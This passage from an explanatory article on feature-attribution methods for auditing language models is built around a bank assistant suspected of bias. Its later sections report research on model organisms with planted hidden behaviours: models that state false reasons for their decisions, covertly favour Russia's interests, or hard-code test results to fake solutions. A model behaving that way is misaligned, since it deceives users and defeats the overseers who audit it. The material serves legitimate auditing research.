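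In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The target can also be the whole answer. The usual score is then the answer's log-probability, the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

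*log p(y₁…y_T | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)*

To measure how much attribution goes to a model's own words, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting markers 36%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the question's low share that the model largely ignored it.

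The bank's auditor could easily make this mistake. If the assistant writes "I'm sorry, but I can't", an attribution for "can't" will probably highlight "sorry". That reasonably explains why "can't" came next, but not what in the customer's message led to the apology. To find that out, the auditor should attribute the refusal only to the prompt. When Nguyen did this, on average only 56% of the five top-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

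Attribution scores also depend on the scale used to measure the model's output. Nguyen computed attributions for the same generated token's raw score, probability and log-probability, and the rank correlations between the resulting orderings of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

Explaining the log-probability of a whole answer can be misleading because it depends on the exact wording. Removing "please" from a message might make one wording of a refusal less likely without making the model less likely to refuse. If the auditor cares about the decision, she can generate many answers to each altered message, sort them into refusals and non-refusals, and attribute the refusal rate to parts of the message. This adds sampling noise and grading errors. She could avoid the sampling noise by computing the probability of the original answer under each altered message, but that requires an interface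 that scores text she supplies, and it explains only one of the many answers the model might have given.

A model's design can also break a method's guarantees. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the network's many blocks. As Integrated Gradients moves along its line, the router's choices change abruptly, and the gradients don't capture those changes. With 200 steps, the median gap between the total of Nguyen's scores and the change they should have added up to was 47% of that change. Freezing the router's choices reduced the gap to 17%. Yet even with the router unfrozen, removing tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than removing them at random for 91% of the outputs tested, so scores that don't add up can still rank tokens usefully. Impossibility theorems for complete methods also show that a correct total doesn't guarantee useful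 scores.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), the tool by Rauba and colleagues, works from generated text alone. It swaps each token for its nearest neighbours to approximate a kind of derivative, which is how far the distribution of answers moves per unit of change in a token as the change shrinks towards zero. An auditor can't make an arbitrarily small change to a word, so the nearest neighbour serves as the smallest available step.

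To score the word "urgent", for example, the auditor might replace it with "pressing" and collect 20 answers to each version of the message. An embedding function should place answers with the same meaning close together, even if their wording differs. She then computes the energy distance between the two sets of answers:

*E = 2A − B − C*

*A* is the average distance between an answer to the original message and an answer to the altered one, *B* is that between two answers to the original, and *C* is that between two answers to the altered message. If the replacement has no effect, *E* should be close to zero.

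The paper also describes a simpler comparison of *A* and *B* alone, which can miss a large effect. Suppose the assistant refuses the original message half the time and the altered message every time, and the distance between two answers is 1 if only one is a refusal and 0 otherwise. *A* and *B* are then both 0.5, so the comparison detects no effect. But *C* is 0, because every answer to the altered message is a refusal, and *E* is 0.5.

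DBSA repeats the calculation for each neighbour and each place where the token occurs, then averages the energy distances and their p-values. Averaging can hide an important result. If one of five neighbours gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four average 0.5, the overall average is 0.40, which looks like no effect. An auditor would do better to examine each neighbour's result separately and correct for the number of tests.

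Rauba and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two kinds of prompt. In a legal contract, words such as "agreement" and "California" had large effects, while "governed" had little effect. In a clinical case, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They take this as a sign that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that the test had too few samples to detect a change.

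They also found that three ways of measuring similarity between answers gave consistent results, and that the rankings became steadier with more samples. These checks support the tool's reliability, but they don't show that it finds the right words, because the researchers didn't test it on a case where they already knew which words mattered. They also acknowledge that some tokens have closer neighbours than others. An unusual surname may have no close neighbour, so replacing it is a bigger change, and it may get a higher score for that reason alone.

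### Cheaper models as stand-ins

Another approach is to compute the attribution on a cheaper model and apply it to the expensive one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that LIME explanations for 50 inputs, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Their method computes the explanations on a small proxy model if it passes two checks. First, on a sample of up to 50 inputs, the proxy's explanations must predict how the target model responds to altered inputs at least 90% as well as the target's own explanations do. Then, for each new input, both models must give the same answer.

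They tested 12 models with LIME and KernelSHAP, mainly on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. They report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. For GPT-4o, the best proxy cut the cost about tenfold on sentiment analysis but only about fivefold on multiple-choice questions. The checks rarely approved a bad proxy, with a precision of 94% to 100%, but with LIME they rejected 20% to 24% of the good ones.

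Rauba and colleagues found almost no correlation between GPT-4's word rankings and those of other models, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two studies measured different things. Rauba and colleagues compared rankings of the words in a clinical prompt with free-text answers. Liu and colleagues measured how well an explanation predicted the target's output, using short-answer tasks and only inputs on which the two models agreed. Two explanations can rank the words differently and still lead to similar predictions.

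A proxy that passes both checks could still be a bad choice for the bank. The first check measures average performance on a sample of inputs, and the second compares only the final answers. If the bank's assistant treats Lakshmi worse because of something in its own training or system prompt, a general-purpose proxy may not share that fault and could give the name a score of zero.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a new model to compute attributions. They collect prompts and answers from the target model, then train a network to give genuine pairs a lower number (an "energy") than mismatched ones. A second network learns from the first to pick out the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen sentence of the answer. The finished system has about 181 million parameters and needs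 no further queries to the target.

In one test, the researchers gave the scoring network 500 pairs of prompt sentences, in which one sentence led to a given answer and the other only shared its topic. The network scored the sentence that led to the answer higher 95.4% of the time. The researchers also asked five language models to rate each prompt sentence, and compared these ratings with the finished system's choices for GPT-4o mini. The system's top sentence was among a rater's highest-scored sentences in 64% to 75% of cases. They acknowledge that this agreement shows only that the choices are plausible, not that the chosen sentences influenced the answer. A network that learns which sentences belong together may also be poorly suited to finding bias, since a customer's name has no obvious connection in meaning with a refusal to look into a fee.

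*LAMP* (Local Attribution Mapping Probe) uses the model's own explanations. The model states its reasons and how much weight it gives each one, and the method fits a linear formula linking those weights to the model's reported prediction. In tests on sentiment analysis, controversial-topic detection and the auditing of safety prompts, the fitted formulas broadly agreed with human judgements of explanation quality, and they also agreed with expert assessments of clinical case files. The method can help an auditor check whether the model behaves consistently with the reasons it gives. It is less useful for finding reasons the model leaves out. For example, an assistant that treats customers differently based on their names is unlikely to list the name as a reason.

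### Measuring faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what changes the model's output. Researchers usually test this by changing the input and measuring the effect. If the attribution is faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot (a deletion test), and keeping only those tokens should leave it much the same (a sufficiency test).

Both tests create text that nobody would write. If the researcher cuts "I was charged a $35 fee twice last month, please refund one of them" down to "charged $35 twice refund", the assistant may respond differently because the message is garbled. The change in output then partly measures how the model handles broken sentences, and may be poor evidence of how it processed the original. The deletion test also favours occlusion, because occlusion computes its scores by deleting tokens.

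Zhao and Shan proposed a softer version in 2024. It scales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of keeping that token. Dropped tokens have their embeddings replaced with zeros. There are two measures, one that keeps high-scoring tokens and one that removes them, and both record how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this version. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which brings the model's output closer to the original. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the keeping measure, better than the 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, which kept 18 words.

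Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power *α*, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target *π*. Every method then keeps the same share of the text on average. The researchers repeated the test for values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95 and combined the results into one number per method.

With this correction, random scores came last on the keeping measure, averaged over five datasets, for both the Llama and the Mistral model tested. But on the removal measure, random scores beat three of the eight attribution methods for one model, and for the other they beat two and tied with a third. On both measures, the methods generally beat random scores only when *π* was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Grad-ELLM did best on the removal measure, but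 Huang and Chan introduce it in the same paper, so it needs an independent test. They note that the corrected measures still rely on zeroed embeddings, which may not resemble natural text.

These results are a reason not to treat a highlighted word as a finding. The bank's auditor can check a highlighted word by probing the model with naturally worded alternatives, which avoids garbled text.

### Do the scores survive a typo?

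An explanation is hard to rely on if it changes whenever a customer misspells a word. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They used occlusion because they assumed that companies often reach their models only through an API. They identified the most important word in a text, altered the text slightly, and checked whether the most important word had changed. The alterations included typos, missing or reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. The test covered 64,800 cases across six models and three datasets.

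For BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that companies use as classifiers, the top word changed in about 47% of cases. For four newer generative models from the Qwen and Llama families, it changed in 12.5%. The largest of these, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 8.3%, but its explanations cost about 636 times as much as BERT's. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the newer ones, while synonyms and back-translation changed it in no more than about 3% for either group.

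Results from a live chat service would probably be less stable. The researchers ran the models themselves and used label probabilities, with deterministic decoding for the generative models, so they avoided the sampling noise and server effects that an outside auditor would face.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation can be consistent and still misleading. Occlusion can produce such explanations. When any one of several words in a text would be enough to produce the model's answer, as with the either-word assistant, removing one of them may barely change the probability, so every word scores about zero. The study breaks exact ties with a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so a very confident model could have the same top word before and after a typo merely because that word comes first in the sentence.

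## Can attribution scores predict what a model will do when its input changes?

People who look at attribution scores usually want to know what the model would do with a different input. A customer whose request the assistant has refused wants to know what to change in her message, and an auditor wants to know whether a different name would have changed the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of methods including Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a widely used way of computing Shapley values), predictions based on the scores can, in the worst case, be no better than random guesses.

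### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. The scores of a complete method add up to the change in output from the baseline. When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, that means the change from the model's average output:

*Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]*

Here *X* is an input drawn at random from the baseline distribution.

Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature, so that *f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …* For such a model, a linear method gives feature *j* the same score as it would if *fⱼ* were the whole model. Together, the two properties leave the method no choice about the score:

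*φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]*

This formula contains the output at the actual input and an average over the baseline, but not the slope at *x* or the output at any particular nearby input.

### Three assistants with the same score

Suppose a customer disputes a $50 fee, and the assistant's decision depends only on the size of the fee. The baseline is a fee drawn evenly from the range $0 to $100. Three hypothetical assistants all refuse with probability 0.2 when the fee is close to $0 or $100, but they differ in between:

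- The "rising" assistant's refusal probability climbs in a straight line from 0.2 at $40 to 0.8 at $60, then drops back to 0.2 at $80.
- The "falling" assistant is its mirror image. The probability climbs from 0.2 at $20 to 0.8 at $40, then drops back to 0.2 at $60.
- The "flat" assistant's probability climbs from 0.2 at $15 to 0.5 at $45, stays there until $55, then drops back to 0.2 at $85.

| Assistant | Refusal probability at $50 | At $55 | Average from $0 to $100 | Score for the $50 fee |
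|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Falling | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Any complete method gives the fee a score of 0.18 for all three. An auditor who sees only that score can't tell whether a slightly larger fee would make a refusal more likely, less likely or neither. A single baseline of $0 doesn't help, because the score is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for all three.

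### What the theorem says

Suppose the auditor has a rule that takes the scores and announces whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as refusing more often when the fee goes up slightly. The rule can be as sophisticated as she likes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports the behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report the behaviour when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case figures, for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods,

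*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

A biased coin that lands on "rising" 70% of the time does just as well, since it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3 regardless of what the model does.

Of the three assistants, the rising and falling ones both have a score of 0.18, so a rule that outputs "rising" with probability *q* for that score does so for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most *q* and its specificity at most 1 − *q*.

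The general proof assumes first that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near *x* doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and neural networks can easily represent those. It also assumes that the baseline includes some inputs outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. One can then take two models that behave differently near *x* and change them elsewhere until their averages over the baseline match. With many features, one adds the same functions of the other features to both models. Linearity then makes the whole list of scores identical, so the other features' scores don't help the auditor tell the models apart.

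The theorem applies to some common uses of attribution, including recourse (telling a person what to change to get a different decision) and checking for spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't. The fee has a positive score for the flat assistant even though small changes in the fee don't change the assistant's answer.

### A score with the wrong sign

The score can also have the wrong sign. For example, the one-feature model *f(x) = x² − x* outputs 0 at *x* = 1. Over a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, *x²* averages 1/3 and *x* averages 0, so *E[f]* = 1/3. A complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

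A small increase in *x* raises the output here, despite the negative score. The slope is 2*x* − 1, which is +1 at *x* = 1, and raising *x* to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The score of −1/3 correctly reflects that the output is lower than the baseline average, but it doesn't mean that a slightly higher *x* would lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a related sign error occurs for a family of functions that includes this one, but their proof assumes a condition on the baseline that the even spread used here doesn't meet.

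### What happened with trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary models behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attribution scores revealed the behaviour of trained neural networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better.

These experiments matter because nobody designed the networks to make the methods give misleading scores. But the networks were small and classified images or rows of data, so the results are only indirect evidence about a chat model with billions of weights.

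### Asking the model directly

The same paper has a positive result for a much simpler approach, querying the model. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the fee affects the assistant's output anywhere in a certain range. She picks *n* fees at random from that range, queries the model with each, and reports an effect if any output differs from the original. If the fee has no effect in the range, no output will differ, so she never raises a false alarm and the specificity is 1.

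Now suppose that at some fee in the range the output differs from the original by at least *ε*. If the output can't change by more than *L* per dollar, then any fee less than *ε/L* away from that one also gives a different output. This makes a window 2*ε/L* wide. In a range of width *δ*, a random fee falls in the window with probability 2*ε*/(*Lδ*), which gives

*sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ*

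This has the same form as the chance of seeing a rare fault at least once in *n* calls. If the window covers 40% of the range, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together, because a random query has to fall in the window for all of them at once. Bilodeau and colleagues give a ten-feature example that takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. At 40% per feature, a query succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. By the formula, 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. Reaching 90% with twenty features would take about 210 million. The calculation also assumes that the whole window lies inside the range. If the sensitive point is at a corner of the range, half the window is lost for each feature, and ten features could need about a thousand times as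 many queries.

An auditor can avoid most of this work by asking a narrow question, such as whether the assistant treats Lakshmi differently from Emily, which involves one feature and two values.

The perfect specificity depends on the model giving the same output for the same input. A live service's answers vary from call to call, so a rule that reports any difference would constantly raise false alarms. The auditor would have to compare refusal rates over many calls and accept some chance of both false alarms and missed differences.

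### Do the results carry over to text?

Rauba and colleagues know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for language models, especially for open-ended text. The proofs by Bilodeau and colleagues use features that can vary continuously, such as a fee, whereas a word is either in the message or not. When there is only one word and the baseline omits it, this difference removes the problem, because the score is the output with the word minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting it.

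The problem returns with two words. The either-word and both-words assistants have the same Shapley values, but deleting "lawyer" helps only with the both-words assistant. A rule that uses the scores to predict whether the deletion will help therefore has the same limit, a specificity of at most 1 − sensitivity.

A feature that influences the decision can also get a Shapley value of zero or close to it, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this effect. Suppose an assistant refuses with probability 0.9 when exactly one of the two words is present, and 0.1 otherwise. Adding "lawyer" first raises the probability by 0.8, and adding it second lowers it by 0.8, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Yet deleting "lawyer" from a message with both words would raise the refusal probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

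Even without completeness, attribution scores can fail to predict the effect of deletions. For the both-words assistant, deleting "lawyer", "chargeback" or both lowers the refusal probability by 0.8. Occlusion gives each word a score of 0.8, which is right for the single deletions but predicts a drop of 1.6 for the double one. Scores of 0.4 are right for the double deletion but wrong by 0.4 for each single one. The errors across the three deletions total 0.8 either way, and no other pair of scores gives a smaller total. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives similar lower bounds for any attribution method when the output depends on a product of many features that are each present or absent. It conjectures that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features.

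### One score per word

Another reason for doubt is that nearly all language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention, a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. If a message is just the word "refund" repeated several times, the average of the identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the output of a very simple transformer doesn't change with the number of repeats. In an additive model, where each token has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights, every repeat would move the output by the same amount.

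Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* to prove that a single-layer transformer can't represent any additive model except trivial ones. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which tell a model where each token is, but their experiments suggest that the finding also holds for practical models that have them. They propose giving each token two scores instead of one: its own effect, and how much weight it carries when other tokens are present.

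Their conclusion that additive explanations can't describe a transformer's behaviour well seems too strong. The proof rules out an exact match over all possible messages, but not a good approximation for variations on one message. *ContextCite* (2024) is evidence that such approximations can work. For each answer, the method removes different parts of the source text, records the probability the model still assigns to the answer, and fits a linear formula to the results. With 256 altered versions of the source per answer, the formula's predictions were "broadly faithful" on random examples from one summarisation dataset and two question-answering datasets. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know which passage of the bank's fee policy an answer relied on, but less relevant to a change of name, because the formula is fitted to removals, not replacements.

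A linear formula may not be enough for long inputs. *SPEX* (2025) fits a formula that adds terms for combinations of features, such as 0.8 for "lawyer" and "chargeback" together. On inputs too long for earlier methods that score combinations, it was significantly more faithful than methods with one score per feature in all three datasets tested. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination it found was the three sentences people had labelled as relevant.

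*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tests Integrated Gradients more directly, by comparing its scores with the measured effect of removing tokens in two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten random examples per model, the correlation was lower when the researchers included every token. They suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, where noise matters more. If that is right, the scores are better for finding the few tokens that matter most than for predicting the effect of a particular token. They would be least reliable for an auditor who suspects that a name has a modest effect.

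### Why gradients are only a partial way out

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For a smooth model, a nonzero gradient correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall after a small enough change in the input. For example, the gradient of *x² − x* at *x* = 1 is +1, and the function increases when *x* increases slightly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how the two kinds of method are related. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give a score of zero to any feature with no influence on the output. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. If the model is a straight line, the remainder is zero and the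 score has the right sign for any increase above the baseline. For *x² − x* at *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0, the gradient part is 1 and the remainder is −1, so the score is 0. With a baseline of −1, the two parts are 2 and −4, so the score is −2.

Gradients help less with text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakshmi" moves the input from one point in the embedding space to another, and the model's output may curve a good deal in between, so the gradient at "Emily" could be a poor guide to what the assistant does with "Lakshmi". Experiments are needed to show how useful gradients are on real language models.

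### Replies and later theory

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues, but some later work describes them inaccurately. The theorems limit what anyone can infer from the scores of methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

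Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together, as a customer's name and email address tend to. The order of two such features is then decided by chance. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models, which is hard to apply at a bank that has one model in service.

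Other researchers have redefined the scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. In their simplest example, which has two features, the score for one feature is the model's average output when that feature keeps its current value and the other varies. This score doesn't show how the output would change if the feature took another value. To learn that, the auditor would have to compute the score at the new value too, which means querying the model with the change she wanted to know about.

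*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids all the known cases where the old one gave unsatisfactory results. This is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions in cases nobody has examined. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that scores parts of a model's internals only relative to each other, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that its scores are accurate. Someone still has to check them against what the model does.

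*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only for a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Tests that delete or mask words can fail the training condition, so *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes testing attributions with edits that keep the text natural.

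For the bank, the stated change could be replacing one customer's name with another, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points in the refusal rate. Messages signed with different names are ordinary text, so the training condition is probably met for common names. The auditor would check the predictions by swapping the names and counting the refusals.

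## Which approach finds behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the bank's assistant can't tell whether nothing is wrong or she missed something. Researchers avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model, then giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. For example, they might train a copy of the assistant to refuse whenever a message mentions a chargeback and the account is less than a year old, then score the auditor's report against that rule. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

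So far, black-box methods have done best when the auditor could get the model to reveal the planted behaviour in its own words. Feature attribution has helped when the model gave no reasons or false ones, but the gain was only a few percentage points, and the evidence comes mainly from one large experiment.

### Ten fields and a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each copy makes yes-or-no decisions about cars to buy, films to watch or requests that may break a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with numbers (such as price). For each copy, they generated a random decision tree, a series of tests on single fields that ends in yes or no. A tree of depth 1 uses one field ("yes if the car does 32 miles per gallon or less"),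 and a tree of depth 4 uses four. The researchers trained each copy on 100,000 examples of its rule and kept it only if its answers were more than 95% accurate.

The researchers also varied whether and how they trained the models to explain their answers. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to follow one rule while citing a different rule that used none of the same fields. The rest had no training in explanations, and when asked for a reason, they mostly gave none or made one up.

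The auditor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the target model's answers and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs, and accuracy is the share on which its answer matched the target's. Most versions of the auditor also got one extra kind of information about the same ten inputs. One kind was the target's stated reason, which the researchers obtained by prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer ("yes, because") and letting the model continue.

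| Information besides the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | Field F1, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
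| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

The bottom three rows cover methods that read a model's internal state, none of which helped reliably. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder lists the internal features that are active, and circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

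Asking the model for its reason worked best when the reason was true. When the reason was false, the auditor did slightly worse than with no extra information, and it named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%).

Without explanations, both gradient methods beat the ten answers alone in all three scenarios. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy, about 2 points either way, overlap. This overlap understates the evidence for a difference, because every method was tested on the same models and the same ten inputs, and much of the spread comes from some rules being harder than others.

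Field F1 measures whether the auditor found the right fields, even if it got the thresholds wrong. It combines precision *P*, the share of named fields that belong to the rule, with recall *R*, the share of the rule's fields that the auditor named:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

In one example, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but the auditor named only colour and drivetrain. The auditor's precision was 1 and its recall 2/3, giving an F1 of 0.8, but its predictions were right only 75% of the time.

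The gap between finding the fields that matter and predicting answers grew with tree depth. At depth 4, relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. If the 16 endings of a tree that deep are equally likely, ten random inputs reach seven or eight of them on average. Knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the answers at the others.

### Relevance patching

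Pando's plain gradient method takes the gradient of the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" and adds up the gradient's size over the tokens in each field. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the backward pass that computes the gradients.

The change matters where a component's output has levelled off, as the function tanh does for large inputs. At an input of 2, tanh outputs 0.96 but its slope is only 0.07, so gradient times input credits the input with 0.14. Relevance patching replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, 0.48, which recovers the full 0.96. Elsewhere in the network, it treats attention weights and the scaling factors that keep activations in range as constants. Where two signals are multiplied, it gives each half the credit.

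The scores are still noisy for a single input. One model's rule was to answer yes for used cars. For one used BMW, relevance patching correctly gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but the price, which was not part of the rule, scored 6.82. The auditor therefore also saw each field's average score over the ten inputs.

### Gains that don't come from looking inside

A white-box tool can seem to succeed at revealing something that the auditor could have learned by asking. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To avoid it, they gave every version of the auditor the same ten answers. They also proved a limit on what a tool can add:

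*A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )*

*D* is the set of labelled answers, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. *A* is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach using *X* and the information in brackets. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*.

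Suppose everything known so far makes a yes 60% likely. The best guess is then yes, which is right 60% of the time. A tool can improve on this only by changing the probability. If the tool raises it to 90% half the time and lowers it to 30% the other half, the best guesses are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average. The proof shows that the gain can't exceed the average size of these changes, which is limited by the amount of information the tool provides (by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result). For example, 0.01 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) allows a gain of at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. If the model has already stated its whole rule truthfully, the tool can't provide any more information.

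A tool can also give an auditor information without making their best guess more accurate. If the probability that the answer is yes starts at 90%, a tool might raise it to 100% half the time and lower it to 80% the other half. The best guess is yes in both cases, so it is still right 90% of the time.

The limit applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one, so a tool could help it by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in the ten answers. Another result in the same study suggests that this accounts for part of the gain. A simple program generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that agreed with the ten answers, and took a majority vote. Without looking inside the model, it reached 77.1% when there were no explanations and 78.5% when they were false, against 79.7% and 78.7% for relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage because it relied on the rule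 being a small tree, which nobody auditing a real assistant could assume. It was also worse at finding the right fields, with an F1 of 68.0% against 78.4%.

Relevance patching had its largest advantage when few answers were available. With three labelled inputs instead of ten, it led the three-answer version of the ten-answer method by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the gap narrowed as the number of inputs rose towards 50. This advantage is of limited practical use because relevance patching needs the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can usually run as many queries as they like. The outside auditor of the bank's assistant may have to limit her queries, but she can't compute relevance patching without the weights.

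### Why gradients helped and other readings didn't

To find out what each method was picking up, the researchers examined the scores for the five fields with two values in 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of field, from the field's value, and from whether the rule used the field.

For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field explained 56% of the variation beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and at most 2.3% for the other methods. With the logit lens, the field's identity alone explained 47% of the variation.

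One version of the sparse autoencoder method counted the active features whose descriptions mentioned each field. The count for the car's condition averaged 123 when the rule used that field and 110 when it didn't, while the count for colour was zero either way. The features showed that the model had registered the car's condition, but gave little indication of whether it affected the decision. An auditor who found features for Indian names inside the bank's assistant would face the same difficulty, since any competent model has to read the signature.

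Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours, which produced 78 versions. The best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and most of the gains were within the margin of error. The agent proposed changing field values to see how the target reacted, but the researchers refused because the rules didn't allow new inputs. Pando therefore compares attribution with a few random observations, and leaves out the experiments that make black-box probing powerful.

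### An auditor with no hint about what to look for

AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, sets a more open task. Its 56 main targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, can choose its own queries, and the researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

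With plain chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three further tools change how it gets text from the target:

- prefilling the start of the assistant's reply;
- user sampling, in which the target writes the user's message instead of the assistant's;
- text completion, in which the target continues a piece of raw text with no chat format.

Access to one of these tools alone didn't help, and success stayed at 34.5% to 35.0%. The researchers then added scaffolding, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool, runs them and returns the results. Success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user sampling and 58.0% with text completion. White-box tools did worse than these three, and one that steered the model's activations towards honesty cut success to 22.3%.

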